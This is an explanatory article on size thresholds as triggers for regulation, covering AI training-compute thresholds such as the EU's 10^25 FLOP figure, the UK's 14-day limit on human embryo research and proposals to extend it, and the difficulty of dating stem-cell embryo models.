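# Size thresholds as triggers for ethical and regulatory review of novel minds

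## What a size threshold is and what it stands in for

A size threshold is a rule that imposes a duty or a prohibition when a measured quantity passes a set number. A company may have to notify a regulator, a committee may have to examine an experiment, or the work may have to stop. Such rules are common in law, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several examples. The Federal Reserve supervises US banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union have extra duties, and children's products may contain no more than 100 parts per million of lead.

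Lawmakers and scientific bodies have also applied size thresholds, or considered applying them, to things whose nature is in dispute. Many countries count the days a human embryo has spent in a laboratory dish. The European Union counts the arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some proposals would measure the size or complexity of brain tissue grown from stem cells. "Size" is a loose word here, since it has to cover age as well, but each rule sets one number and attaches a consequence to passing it.

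### Review thresholds and hard limits

A review threshold is a number that triggers notification, scrutiny or extra duties when crossed but forbids nothing by itself, whereas a hard limit is a number past which the activity must stop. The lead rule is a hard limit, because a shop may not sell a toy with too much lead in it, and so is the 14-day rule for human embryos. The bank rule is a review threshold, because a bank that grows past $250 billion may keep operating under more supervision. The EU's figure for AI models, 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros), is also a review threshold. The developer of a model above it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents, and may then continue (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

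The number alone does not show what kind of rule it triggers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which set a numerical threshold for training. One would ban training above 10^25 operations. Two would require a licence from 10^25 and ban training above 10^27. The strictest would start monitoring at 10^22 and ban training above 10^24. Training just above 10^25 operations therefore means paperwork in the EU, a licence under two of the proposed agreements and a ban under the other two.

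Several of these proposals set a review threshold below a hard limit, as older industries do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable. Tiers can also be defined without numbers. Under *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities*, a chapter of the International Society for Stem Cell Research's guidelines, an oversight committee decides whether a proposal is exempt, needs review and monitoring, or is not permissible.

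### Danger to others and moral status

Operations and days are proxies, used because they are easy to measure. They stand in for something that matters but is hard to measure, which in these cases can be either of two things.

A size threshold can stand in for danger to people. The EU uses its threshold as a sign of "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause, which does not cover the models' own welfare. The European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives examples such as risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over the model.

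The other is the moral status of the entity. A being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake, and not just because somebody owns it or is fond of it. Many philosophers tie this to sentience, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. Others think that belonging to the human species or having the potential to become a person is enough, even without sentience.

Most of the entities that raise this question are biological. A human embryo is the organism that develops from a fertilised egg during roughly its first eight weeks. By day 5 or 6 it is a blastocyst, which ISSCR's *Glossary* (2025) describes as an outer layer of cells around a fluid-filled cavity and an inner cell mass. At about day 14 the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the start of the body plan. The embryo's cells then begin to separate into three broad types, according to *The 14-Day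 Embryo Rule*. Once the streak has formed, the embryo can probably no longer split into identical twins. An embryo model is a structure grown from stem cells, without fertilisation, that imitates an early embryo. A neural organoid is a small three-dimensional piece of brain-like tissue, also grown from human stem cells, and an assembloid is two or more organoids joined so that their cells connect.

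Danger and moral status can easily occur separately. An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen is dangerous whether or not it feels anything, and an organoid in pain would threaten nobody. A threshold chosen to identify one is therefore not evidence about the other, even when the same quantity might plausibly be related to both.

A number can also be more a political settlement than a proxy. The main purpose of the 14-day rule was to leave room for embryo research while accommodating people with very different views of the embryo. The Hastings Center's *Call to Revisit a Line in the Sand Limiting Human Embryo Research* reports a historical analysis that found the rule "was never intended to be a bright line" for the onset of moral status.

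### Why regulators count size at all

One reason to base a threshold on training computation is that a developer can estimate it before the run starts, and usually has to in order to budget for it. Developers can't test what a model can do until it exists, and its effects on the public appear only after release. *The California Report* concludes that a regulator can hardly impose a duty about how to handle training data if the developer only learns after release that the duty applies.

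Size is also easy to measure, and larger training runs cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and those for 10^26 about $70 million, at what they call an optimistic rental price. A threshold in that range does not cover most university groups and small firms, so they need no explicit exemption.

Outsiders can in principle check the figure too, since a cloud company knows how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. This is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Self-reporting has gone badly before. According to *The California Report*, an earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered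 them, and "widespread null compliance" followed.

The remaining advantage of a size threshold, probably the biggest one for embryos, is that people can agree on a count without agreeing on anything deeper, though they still dispute where to set the limit. Someone who thinks an embryo is a person from fertilisation and someone who thinks it is a cluster of cells can both tell when fourteen days have passed. The Hastings Center's account quotes the view that neither a total ban nor having no limits at all would have been good policy "in a pluralistic society", and *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule* credits the rule's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has built. Similarly, experts who disagree sharply about catastrophic risk from AI can still agree on how much computation a company used.

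### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step by a computer. This total is different from FLOP per second, which chip makers use to quote a chip's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip performing 312 trillion operations per second completes 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Reaching 10^25 in that week would take about 53,000 of these chips running constantly at full speed, which no real training run achieves.

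For language models there is a standard shortcut, which the European Commission (2025) includes in the annex to its guidelines for developers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

In the formula C ≈ 6PD, C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens the model learns from, where a token is a word or part of one. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic steps per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many steps, which adds four more.

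Take a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little under the EU's threshold, and training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would put it over. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent. For this model, that margin runs from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, which includes the threshold.

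The shortcut suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Sparse models use only some of their parameters at a time, so the full parameter count gives too high a figure. A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission does this for a small language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, assuming they ran at half their peak speed, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations.

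Sources also differ on what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the research linking compute to performance is based on that run and because later fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent when they wrote. The Commission also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, so one model can have two defensible totals. Neither total includes inference compute, the operations a finished model performs each time it answers or acts. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found none that imposes a duty based on inference compute.

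### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Training compute is linked to harm only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, which tends to go with greater ability, which in turn tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler describe this chain and concede that every link in it is imperfect. A regulator can set a threshold at several points along the chain.

A compute threshold applies at the start, to the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold applies later, to what the model can do, usually as shown in tests. OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk, for example, covers a model that can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A risk threshold applies at the end and states how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight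 and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

A model can cross a capability threshold without crossing a risk threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording with that of Google DeepMind, whose cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model could meet OpenAI's description but not DeepMind's, for instance because few attackers can access it.

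Regulating by risk directly is difficult, even though harm is the underlying concern, because expected harm is hard to calculate. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attacks a year by the chance that one succeeds and the damage when it does, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They could fill in this formula for cyberattacks only with values they describe as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

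Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to pick out models for a closer look, capability thresholds to trigger most of the safety measures, and risk estimates to help decide where to set the capability thresholds. Heim and Koessler sensibly add that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duty it triggers should be. *The California Report* similarly concludes that compute thresholds, if regulators use them at all, work best as an inexpensive first screen.

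Not everyone accepts this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would make compute the main trigger even for halting development. It argues that tests find only the dangers someone thought to test for, and would use test results to adjust the compute threshold over time. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some researchers favour compute thresholds, some would avoid them as poor proxies, and others would use them only in combination with measures closer to risk. The possibility of unknown dangers is a good reason to review many systems but a weaker reason to halt development, because halting at a compute threshold assumes that those dangers lie mostly above it. Whether they do depends on how well compute still tracks ability.

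### Misses and false alarms

Any proxy produces misses (cases that needed review but fell below the threshold) and false alarms (cases above the threshold that did not need review). Suppose a regulator oversees 200 AI systems, of which 10 need review. If the threshold flags 30 systems, including 8 of those 10, there are 2 misses and 22 false alarms.

| | Needs review | Needs none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
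| Above the threshold | 8 | 22 (false alarms) | 30 |
| Below the threshold | 2 (misses) | 168 | 170 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The regulator has caught 80 percent of the systems that matter, but nearly three quarters of its files cover systems that did not need review. Whether that is a good result depends on how much work each file takes and how much harm could come from missing a system that matters.

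Raising the threshold flags fewer systems, so false alarms can only fall or stay level and misses can only rise or stay level. Lowering it does the opposite. If 10 systems need review, a high threshold might flag 12 systems, 5 of them correctly, with 7 false alarms and 5 misses. A lower one might flag 70, including all 10 that need review, with 60 false alarms. Changing the threshold never reduces both errors at once. To do that, the regulator needs a better measure, or a second check on the systems it has flagged.

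The filter idea is attractive because a second check can clear the 22 systems that turn out to be harmless. It can't catch the 2 misses, because nobody reviews them. So if the first look takes little effort, there is a case for setting a review threshold low. False alarms do more harm under a hard limit, because each of the 22 projects would have to stop for no reason.

False alarms are also easier to detect than misses, because they appear in the regulator's own files, usually with a complaint. When the concern is danger to others, a miss may be discovered once the harm happens. A miss about moral status may never be discovered, because no accepted test would show that an organoid or a model below the threshold had been suffering. The regulator could then count the cases its threshold flags, but would have no way to tell how many cases need review.

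## The 14-day limit on human embryo research

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm in a laboratory dish, was born in England in 1978. Governments now had to decide what researchers could do with human embryos outside the body. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare accepted research on IVF embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, by which time an embryo has normally finished embedding in the womb. A British committee proposed the same limit in 1984. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), an ethics briefing by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, traces the rule to these two reports.

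The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the British committee, which the government had set up in 1982. It considered "how it is right to treat the human embryo" and left aside when life or personhood begins. It concluded that the law should give embryos some, but not absolute, protection. Parliament adopted the 14-day limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, which also created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). Many other countries have since adopted the same limit.

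### What the Act forbids

Research on a live human embryo in the UK needs a licence from the HFEA. Under the Act, no licence can authorise keeping or using an embryo "after the appearance of the primitive streak". The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of day 14 at the latest, counting the day the embryo's creation began as day 1 and excluding any time the embryo is frozen.

The researcher must stop when the primitive streak appears or when the 14 days end, whichever comes first. The 14 days include the day of creation, which embryologists usually call day 0, so the period ends at the end of their day 13. Under the 1990 wording, the period began when the egg and sperm were mixed. Parliament later moved the start to the beginning of "the process of creating the embryo", which also fits an embryo made by cloning.

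Anyone who breaks the limit faces up to ten years in prison. Research within the limit must be licensed from the embryo's first day, under conditions set out in the Council's companion briefing on the science, also titled *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). A project must serve at least one of eight purposes, such as treating infertility or learning why miscarriages happen. It must have a clear end point and keep records that an inspector can audit, and nobody may transfer a research embryo to a woman.

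The 14-day limit restricts how long embryos may be kept alive, and researchers may study older ones that are already dead. The law firm Bristows explains in *Could research on 16-19 day human embryo provide insight into ban* that scientists in England could lawfully examine an embryo of 16 to 19 days because it was not live. A different statute, the Human Tissue Act 2004, applied to it.

### The reasons for choosing day 14

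The Warnock committee referred to two biological considerations, individuation and sentience, and Warnock herself later stressed a practical one.

Individuation is the emergence of one definite human individual. According to this argument, research before the primitive streak forms cannot wrong anyone in particular, because the embryo can still twin. This is the only one of the committee's reasons that points to roughly day 14. It is weaker than it looks, because a flatworm cut in two can grow into two whole worms, and nobody concludes that there was no worm beforehand. Even if the argument works, it shows only that research before the streak forms wrongs no individual. An embryo does not gain feelings or interests by losing the ability to split, so we need a further argument for why research should stop the next day.

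The sentience argument for the limit is that an embryo with no nervous tissue cannot feel pain. But the central nervous system starts to form only at about day 22, according to LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026), in which the campaign group Right to Life UK argues against any extension. The argument would therefore support a limit several days later equally well. Even day 22 would be cautious, because the first nervous tissue is far from a working system that could carry pain.

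A date has the practical advantage of being easy to enforce. In *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research*, Cook quotes Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14, and everyone can keep and examine records". An inspector can check a logbook much more easily than a faint line of cells under a microscope. This is a good argument for setting the limit in days, but it supports 21 or 28 equally well. Warnock denied that the committee had drawn the number out of a hat, but she more or less conceded this point when she said that it might have been a different one, "though not very greatly different".

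Using a different marker would give a different number of days. The table's timings for the nervous system and heart come from LifeNews, and those for religious traditions come from the Nuffield Council's ethics briefing.

| Marker | Approximate day | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Fertilisation | 0 | A new human organism exists |
| End of implantation | 14 | The US board's marker in 1979 |
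| Primitive streak | 14 | Twinning is probably no longer possible |
| Nervous system begins to form | 22 | First tissue that could later support sentience |
| Heart is beating | 28 | A familiar sign of life |
| Ensoulment in Judaism | 40 | The soul first becomes present |
| Ensoulment for many Islamic commentators | 40 to 120 | Life begins when the soul enters |

The briefing warns against reading the last two rows as permission for any research at earlier stages, since scholars in both traditions also consider the purpose of the research. Christian views range from protecting the embryo from conception to holding that it receives a soul later.

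People who think moral status grows gradually will not see a sudden increase in it at any of these points. The committee's biological reasons support allowing research up to day 14 better than they support forbidding it afterwards. Those reasons are consistent with a range of limits, and day 14 is at the cautious end.

### A limit nobody could reach

For a quarter of a century, the choice of 14 days made no practical difference because human embryos survived in a dish for five or six days at most. According to *Should we extend the 14-day period for cultivating human embryos*, a commentary from the Progress Educational Trust, a British fertility and genetics charity, the limit was a "distinctly theoretical question" until 2016.

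This made the compromise easy to accept, because scientists gave up nothing that they could actually do, and people who were uneasy about the research got a criminal prohibition. The rule's good record before 2016 is therefore weak evidence that researchers will respect a limit that prevents work they could otherwise do, and the years since then are a better test.

In 2016 a team at the University of Cambridge and another at Rockefeller University in New York reported keeping human embryos alive to day 12 or 13. (The Nuffield Council's ethics briefing gives 14 days, but its science briefing and *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* give the lower figures.) In the body, an embryo starts to implant at day 6 or 7, about when earlier cultures had failed. The teams got embryos to attach in the dish and keep developing without womb tissue. The embryos organised themselves to a surprising degree, although they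 did not reproduce every aspect of normal development. The researchers destroyed the embryos as the limit approached.

Since then, researchers have mostly made culture better, with less progress in making it longer. The science briefing describes a three-dimensional culture system from 2020 that reportedly improved survival, and current attempts to add cells from the lining of the womb or build small models of that lining. Researchers have kept monkey embryos alive to about day 27, though not yet reliably, and the same methods may not work for human embryos, which implant differently. As of November 2025, the Council had found no study that took a human embryo past day 14, even in countries where this might be legal.

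It is unclear whether the law or laboratory technique is now the tighter limit on embryo culture. In its ethics briefing, the Council judges that culture past day 14 has probably been possible for almost ten years. Nobody has published a demonstration, however, and an embryo that survives to day 20 in a dish might not resemble one of the same age in the womb. A day limit uses age as a proxy for stage of development, and a cultured embryo may develop more slowly. Embryologists can measure stage directly with the 23 Carnegie stages, which use physical features to divide the first eight weeks of development. The UK rule also refers to a physical feature, the primitive streak, along with a day limit.

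The limit may also discourage research that would stay within it. Sarah Norcross, PET's director, argues in PET's account of its media coverage that the limit dissuades researchers from projects "that even approach 14 days", because permission and funding are harder to get. She is campaigning for an extension, but her claim is plausible because breaking the rule can lead to prison. If she is right, a later limit would also discourage research that comes close to it.

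### From 14 days to 28

Calls for a longer limit came immediately. The philosopher John Harris proposed 21 days in the *Guardian* in the week of the 2016 results. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quotes him as citing an "overwhelming consensus of scientific opinion, as of this week" that culturing embryos for another week would teach scientists a great deal.

The Nuffield Council held a workshop on the 14-day limit. Its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, wrote that participants had found no particular reason to expect rapid progress from culturing embryos for longer. In remarks reported in the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*, Montgomery added that Parliament seemed unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case.

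The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) was the first body to drop the 14-day limit. Its 2016 guidelines had ruled out experiments on embryos past 14 days. The 2021 edition removed that prohibition without proposing another limit, which left such experiments to case-by-case review wherever national law permitted them. Laboratories in countries without a legal limit therefore lost their clearest stopping point. In a letter to *Nature*, excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, researchers who held differing views on embryo research objected that there must be some stage at which it should stop. They wrote that scientists should "reassure the public that they accept limits".

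In *The 14-Day Embryo Rule* (2022), the law professor Henry Greely proposed basing a limit on when researchers need cultured embryos, because nobody had found a stage of development that most people would accept as the place to stop. Researchers need them most in the first four or five weeks after fertilisation, when tissue from miscarriages and abortions is very difficult to obtain. After that, they can use such tissue as another source.

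Warnock's committee based its limit at least partly on what the embryo was like at a given age, whereas Greely's proposal bases it on what researchers can learn from the embryo that they cannot learn elsewhere. The proposed limit is therefore not an estimate of the embryo's moral status, which may be higher at 30 days than at 14, or the same.

In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended extending the limit from 14 days to 28. According to PET's *Health Council of the Netherlands recommends doubling the 14-day limit*, the council's committee found it difficult to identify any point at which culturing embryos for research becomes morally unacceptable. It chose 28 days because organs start to form between days 14 and 28, and researchers can't study this adequately in animals or cultured human cells. Common heart abnormalities and defects of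 the neural tube, the tissue that becomes the brain and spinal cord, probably originate then. The committee would apply the same limit to some embryo-like structures made without fertilisation.

The HFEA followed in November 2024, also recommending a maximum of 28 days. Its chief executive, Thompson, explained the decision in a speech, *The Embryo and the Regulator*. Some people wanted scientists to finish studying the first 14 days before asking for more. The HFEA agreed that there was more to do in that period, but thought scientists need not finish it first because later embryos would yield different knowledge.

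Thompson also appealed to the embryo's "special status", meaning the extra protection it deserves because it could become a person. The HFEA reasoned that, since embryo research is lawful, it is ethical to extract as much value as possible from every embryo used. Research embryos are scarce. The Nuffield Council's science briefing reports that donations in the UK fell from about 17,000 in 2004 to 675 in 2019, and that one intensive laboratory might use 300 in a year. But the argument works only if using an embryo for four weeks is not much worse than using it for two. People who think that moral status grows quickly during the extra two weeks would reject that premise, however scarce embryos are.

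Under the HFEA's proposal, a team that wanted to keep embryos past day 14 would have to persuade a licence committee that its project needed a particular number of days, up to 28. As a general principle, the team would keep embryos for the shortest time that could answer its research question.

### The Nuffield Council's 30-day proposal

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) published the results of what it calls the most extensive review of the limit since Parliament set it. The Council found "a strong case" for an extension and recommended a legal maximum of 30 days. Wellcome, a charity that funds biomedical research, paid for the review.

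Day 30 would be a hard limit, and day 14 would become a review threshold. An applicant wanting to go beyond day 14 would have to justify a specific time limit for the project. The HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. For example, if a team showed that it needed embryos up to day 23 to watch the heart begin to form, keeping an embryo on day 24 would breach its licence, even though the legal maximum would be day 30.

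This design keeps much of what made the old rule workable, because an inspector would still compare a date in a logbook with a numerical limit. But the limit would differ between projects, and a committee would have to choose it. Control of research between days 14 and 30 would therefore depend on how demanding the HFEA's committees were. If they routinely accepted whatever applicants asked for, the project limits would restrict research little more than the legal maximum already does.

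The Council chose 30 days to give researchers more time to study early organ formation and the closure of the neural tube. This tube starts as a flat sheet that folds over and seals. If it fails to seal, the baby can have spina bifida or another serious defect. Textbooks usually put the end of closure at about day 28. This probably explains the extra two days, since a 28-day limit would stop research at about the time scientists could see whether the tube had closed.

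One of the original reasons for stopping at day 14 was the absence of nervous tissue, and the proposed new limit would let researchers watch that tissue form. The new limit is consistent with that reason if what matters is the capacity to feel, since a newly closed neural tube is not a working brain, but not if the purpose was to stay well clear of the nervous system.

### The public dialogue

As part of the review, the Council and Sciencewise, a British programme that runs public discussions about science policy, commissioned a dialogue with more than 200 people. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes two phases. In the first, 129 people from 21 groups joined conversations that partner charities helped to run. The participants included people whom research often overlooks and people with relevant personal experience. In the second, about 100 people broadly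 reflecting the UK population attended a Citizens' Summit, held over six sessions in February and March 2026. They heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith, and considered whether to keep the rule, choose a new fixed limit, or decide case by case.

Most participants wanted a fixed limit in law, but they disagreed about where to put it. They also wanted research to have a clear scientific justification or public benefit, strong and open oversight, and better information for embryo donors. They opposed research on embryos that had developed sentience or the ability to feel pain, and they wanted future regulation to respond to new evidence, particularly about how early either could begin.

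The organisers did not ask participants to vote on an option. So the dialogue supports the Council's preference for a legal maximum over a purely case-by-case system, but it does not show that the public wants 30 days. LifeNews makes this objection and quotes the Council's report, according to which many participants saw the 14-day rule as "a strong basis for public acceptance of the science".

Other evidence on public opinion is mixed. The Council's ethics briefing cites a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people, in which 48 percent favoured extending the limit to 28 days, 19 percent wanted to keep it at 14, 10 percent wanted to ban embryo research and 23 percent did not know. Supporters of the extension made up 62 percent of those who gave an opinion. Participants in a 2023 dialogue were generally open to a modest extension but worried about slippery slopes.

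LifeNews points instead to an HFEA consultation in which 97 percent of 4,563 members of the public opposed a change. The question was whether to let ministers amend parts of the Act through regulations, which could include the 14-day limit, not whether to change the limit itself. Respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the country. Including other respondents, whom LifeNews describes as special interests, lowers opposition to 85 percent of 5,345. Those totals imply that only 91 of the other 782 respondents, about 12 percent, were opposed. The results show that organised opinion is sharply divided, but they are weak evidence of what everyone else thinks.

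### Objections and replies

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, doubts that the 14-day rule was ever a moral constraint. Scientists accepted the limit while they could not reach it, and asked for an extension once they could. Smajdor suggests the rule may have been only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

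The history supports much of this. Harris's appeal to the scientific consensus "as of this week" fits the pattern almost perfectly, and Warnock admitted that the committee could have chosen another number. But a pragmatic settlement can still constrain people. The Council has found no study past day 14 in the decade since the limit came within reach, even in countries where the law might allow one. Technical difficulty may explain part of this, so the absence of such studies doesn't prove that the rule is working.

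Smajdor also questions the promised benefits, because the public hears about them from scientists, who stand to gain most directly from an extension, and because earlier promises of cures from embryonic stem cells now look exaggerated. Speaking for the regulator, Thompson gave a similar example, describing the human-animal hybrid embryos that Parliament debated in 2008 as a scientific dead end. Even the Council's ethics briefing says it is uncertain how closely an embryo cultured past day 14 would match one in the womb.

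Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, replies in the same collection that scientists must study the stages at which congenital conditions, miscarriage and stillbirth originate, which requires going past day 14. Robin Lovell-Badge, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, supports the extension, provided oversight is robust, because so much about this period is unknown. Both had reviewed a draft of the Council's science briefing, which illustrates Smajdor's point about where the information comes from, although it is hard to see who else could have checked it.

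The science briefing lists several successes of embryo research, including improvements to IVF, genetic testing of embryos, and a technique for avoiding inherited mitochondrial disease, from which eight apparently healthy children had been born by July 2025. These came from work on eggs and very young embryos. It is reasonable to hope that studying the third and fourth weeks will also bring benefits, but there is little direct evidence that it will. That hope seems enough to justify letting a few projects apply, but not enough to justify promising patients new treatments.

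For people who oppose all embryo research, the choice between 14 and 30 days is secondary. If an embryo has full moral status from conception, destroying it on day 5 is already wrong. They may still prefer the lower limit, and they can fairly object to the reasoning behind the higher one, because need alone would never justify research on a being with full moral status. PET's *The 14-day rule for human embryonic research in the UK* makes a related criticism of the embryo's special status, quoting the view that this status works as "a mechanism to manage public concerns" and leaves the real question unresolved. It argues that moving the limit later would not help.

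According to Cook, the bioethicist Sophia McCully argues that the present law is itself inconsistent. She points out that a woman can legally end a pregnancy well after day 14 and consent to research on the tissue, while a scientist cannot culture an embryo of the same age that nobody ever intended to implant. Abortion law also has to weigh the interests of a pregnant woman, which are not at stake when an embryo is cultured in a dish, so the comparison is not decisive. It still counts against the claim that an embryo's age alone determines what people may do with it.

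Another worry is that a limit which moves as soon as scientists reach it is not really a limit. The Nuffield Council's ethics briefing sets out the usual slippery-slope argument: if 14 days can become 28, nothing obvious prevents 28 from becoming 60. Some people accept the extension and fear only what will follow. Defenders of reform reply that the rule marks a point where society stops, looks at the evidence and decides whether to go further. On this view, a rule that Parliament could never revise would be worse.

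The limit seems to have held so far. In the ten years since the 2016 experiments, Parliament has not acted, and the Council, which advised patience in 2017, changed its position only after a long review. Still, Greely's approach makes it harder to dismiss the worry that the limit will keep being extended, because a limit based on need moves when the need changes. It has a natural end only because tissue from miscarriages and terminations becomes available from around day 28, and even this tissue is hard to get, according to the ethics briefing. A scientist in 2040 could argue that it is too scarce or too damaged to answer some important question about day 40. Under a purely need-based rule, whether the research could go ahead would depend on the quality of that argument.

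This is a good reason to combine the two approaches. Research need can determine how long each project gets, while the legal maximum is based on the embryo itself, for example by leaving a wide margin before any possibility of sentience. Participants in the public dialogue asked for something similar. The Council's 30 days would probably meet that standard, although the Council justified the number by research need.

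### UK law in December 2026

The limit is still 14 days, as it was in 1990, and the penalty for exceeding it has not changed. The HFEA and the Nuffield Council can only advise, and the HFEA says in its recommendation that any new limit would require a change in the law.

Replacing the number 14 with 30 would not be enough to extend the limit, because the Act also forbids keeping an embryo after the primitive streak appears, at around day 14. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that Thompson confirmed Parliament would also have to remove or change the reference to the streak. If Parliament simply removed it, the law would no longer contain any marker of development, and the limit would depend only on the number of days.

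## Embryo models made from stem cells

A limit measured in days needs an agreed first day, which for an ordinary embryo is the day of fertilisation. Embryo models have no day of fertilisation because researchers grow them from stem cells, and many begin at a stage that an embryo takes several days to reach.

Embryo models are made from pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any tissue in the body. Some can also turn into the supporting tissues around an embryo, such as the placenta and the yolk sac. Researchers use chemicals or added genes to push some of the stem cells towards these supporting tissues, then mix them with untreated cells and leave the mixture to clump. The cells then arrange themselves into layers and cavities, much as they would in an embryo.

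Models differ in how much of an embryo they copy. Blastoids copy the blastocyst, the embryo at day 5 or 6. Gastruloids copy parts of the body plan that forms later, but have no placenta or yolk sac. Axioloids copy little more than the somites, a row of tissue blocks that become the spine and its muscles. The most complete models, including two from 2023, copy a whole embryo just after it implants in the womb.

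### Days in culture and stage of development

Oldak, Wildschutz and colleagues (2023), at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, made one of the two models. *Complete human day 14 post-implantation embryo models from naive ES cells* describes how they treated one batch of stem cells for three days to make placenta-like cells, and another to make cells like those of the yolk sac and nearby connective tissue. They then mixed these with untreated cells in clumps of about 120 cells, three-fifths of them placenta-like. They counted the day of mixing as day 0 and grew the clumps until day 8.

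| Days since mixing | Days since treatment began | Approximate age of the embryo it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 4 | 6 to 7 | 8 days |
| 6 | 9 | 9 to 10 days |
| 8 | 11 | 13 to 14 days |

If a regulator counted from when the cells were mixed, a structure that resembled an embryo at the 14-day legal limit would be on day 8, and the rule would allow six more days of culture. Counting from the first treatment would still allow three more days.

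Adding a fixed correction to the model's day count would not solve this. The model was four or five days ahead of its day count at first, three or four on day 6, and five or six on day 8. Some of this variation may not be real, because the embryo ages are approximate. But Oldak and colleagues also found that structures from the same batch could differ by up to two days in development. The model also never passed through a blastocyst stage, so there is no obvious shared point from which to count days for both the model and an embryo.

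The other 2023 model, from a group led from the University of Cambridge, also skipped the blastocyst. Weatherbee, Gantner and colleagues (2023) found in *Pluripotent stem cell-derived model of the post-implantation human embryo* that four days after the cells were mixed, the model resembled an 8- or 9-day-old embryo.

Time in culture can overstate how far a blastoid has developed. *Stem cell-based embryo models* (Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team kept blastoids in culture for up to 21 days, and that some showed organised development, though less than the best-cultured monkey embryos. A 14-day limit would have stopped that experiment a week earlier, whatever stage the blastoids had reached. *Early human development and stem cell-based human embryo models* notes that some blastoids also form their tissues in a different order from an embryo.

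Determining the age of partial models is even harder. An axioloid has somites, which an embryo acquires in its third and fourth weeks, but it has no brain or placenta, so it makes little sense to give its age in days. Aach, Lunshof and colleagues (2017) anticipated this problem in *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* and argued that no adjustment to the 14-day rule could fix it.

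### The integrated and non-integrated split

The ISSCR's 2021 guidelines tried sorting models by the tissues they contained. A model was "integrated" if it had both the cells that become the body and all the main supporting tissues, and "non-integrated" if it did not. A specialist committee had to approve work on integrated models, while researchers normally only had to report work on non-integrated ones.

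The scheme used supporting tissue as a proxy for how far a model could develop, on the reasoning that a model with placenta-forming cells might one day be able to implant and keep developing. PET's *Complexity without ethics* credits the scheme for its clarity.

Experiments soon suggested that supporting tissue was a weaker predictor of development than had been assumed. Peri-gastruloids have a yolk sac but no placental tissue, so they counted as non-integrated. They still formed a primitive streak and began to form organs, according to *Beyond integration* (Luijkx, Ashtar and colleagues, 2026). Gastruloids can also build complex structures if researchers add the chemical signals that supporting tissue would normally send. ISSCR had drawn partly on work with mouse cells, and PET reports that human supporting tissues develop quite differently.

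The split had some basis. When Oldak and colleagues left out the placenta-like cells, their clumps did not form a proper yolk sac or the flat disc from which the body develops. But supporting tissue seems to be essential in only some methods, so a rule based on it will miss some of the models that develop furthest.

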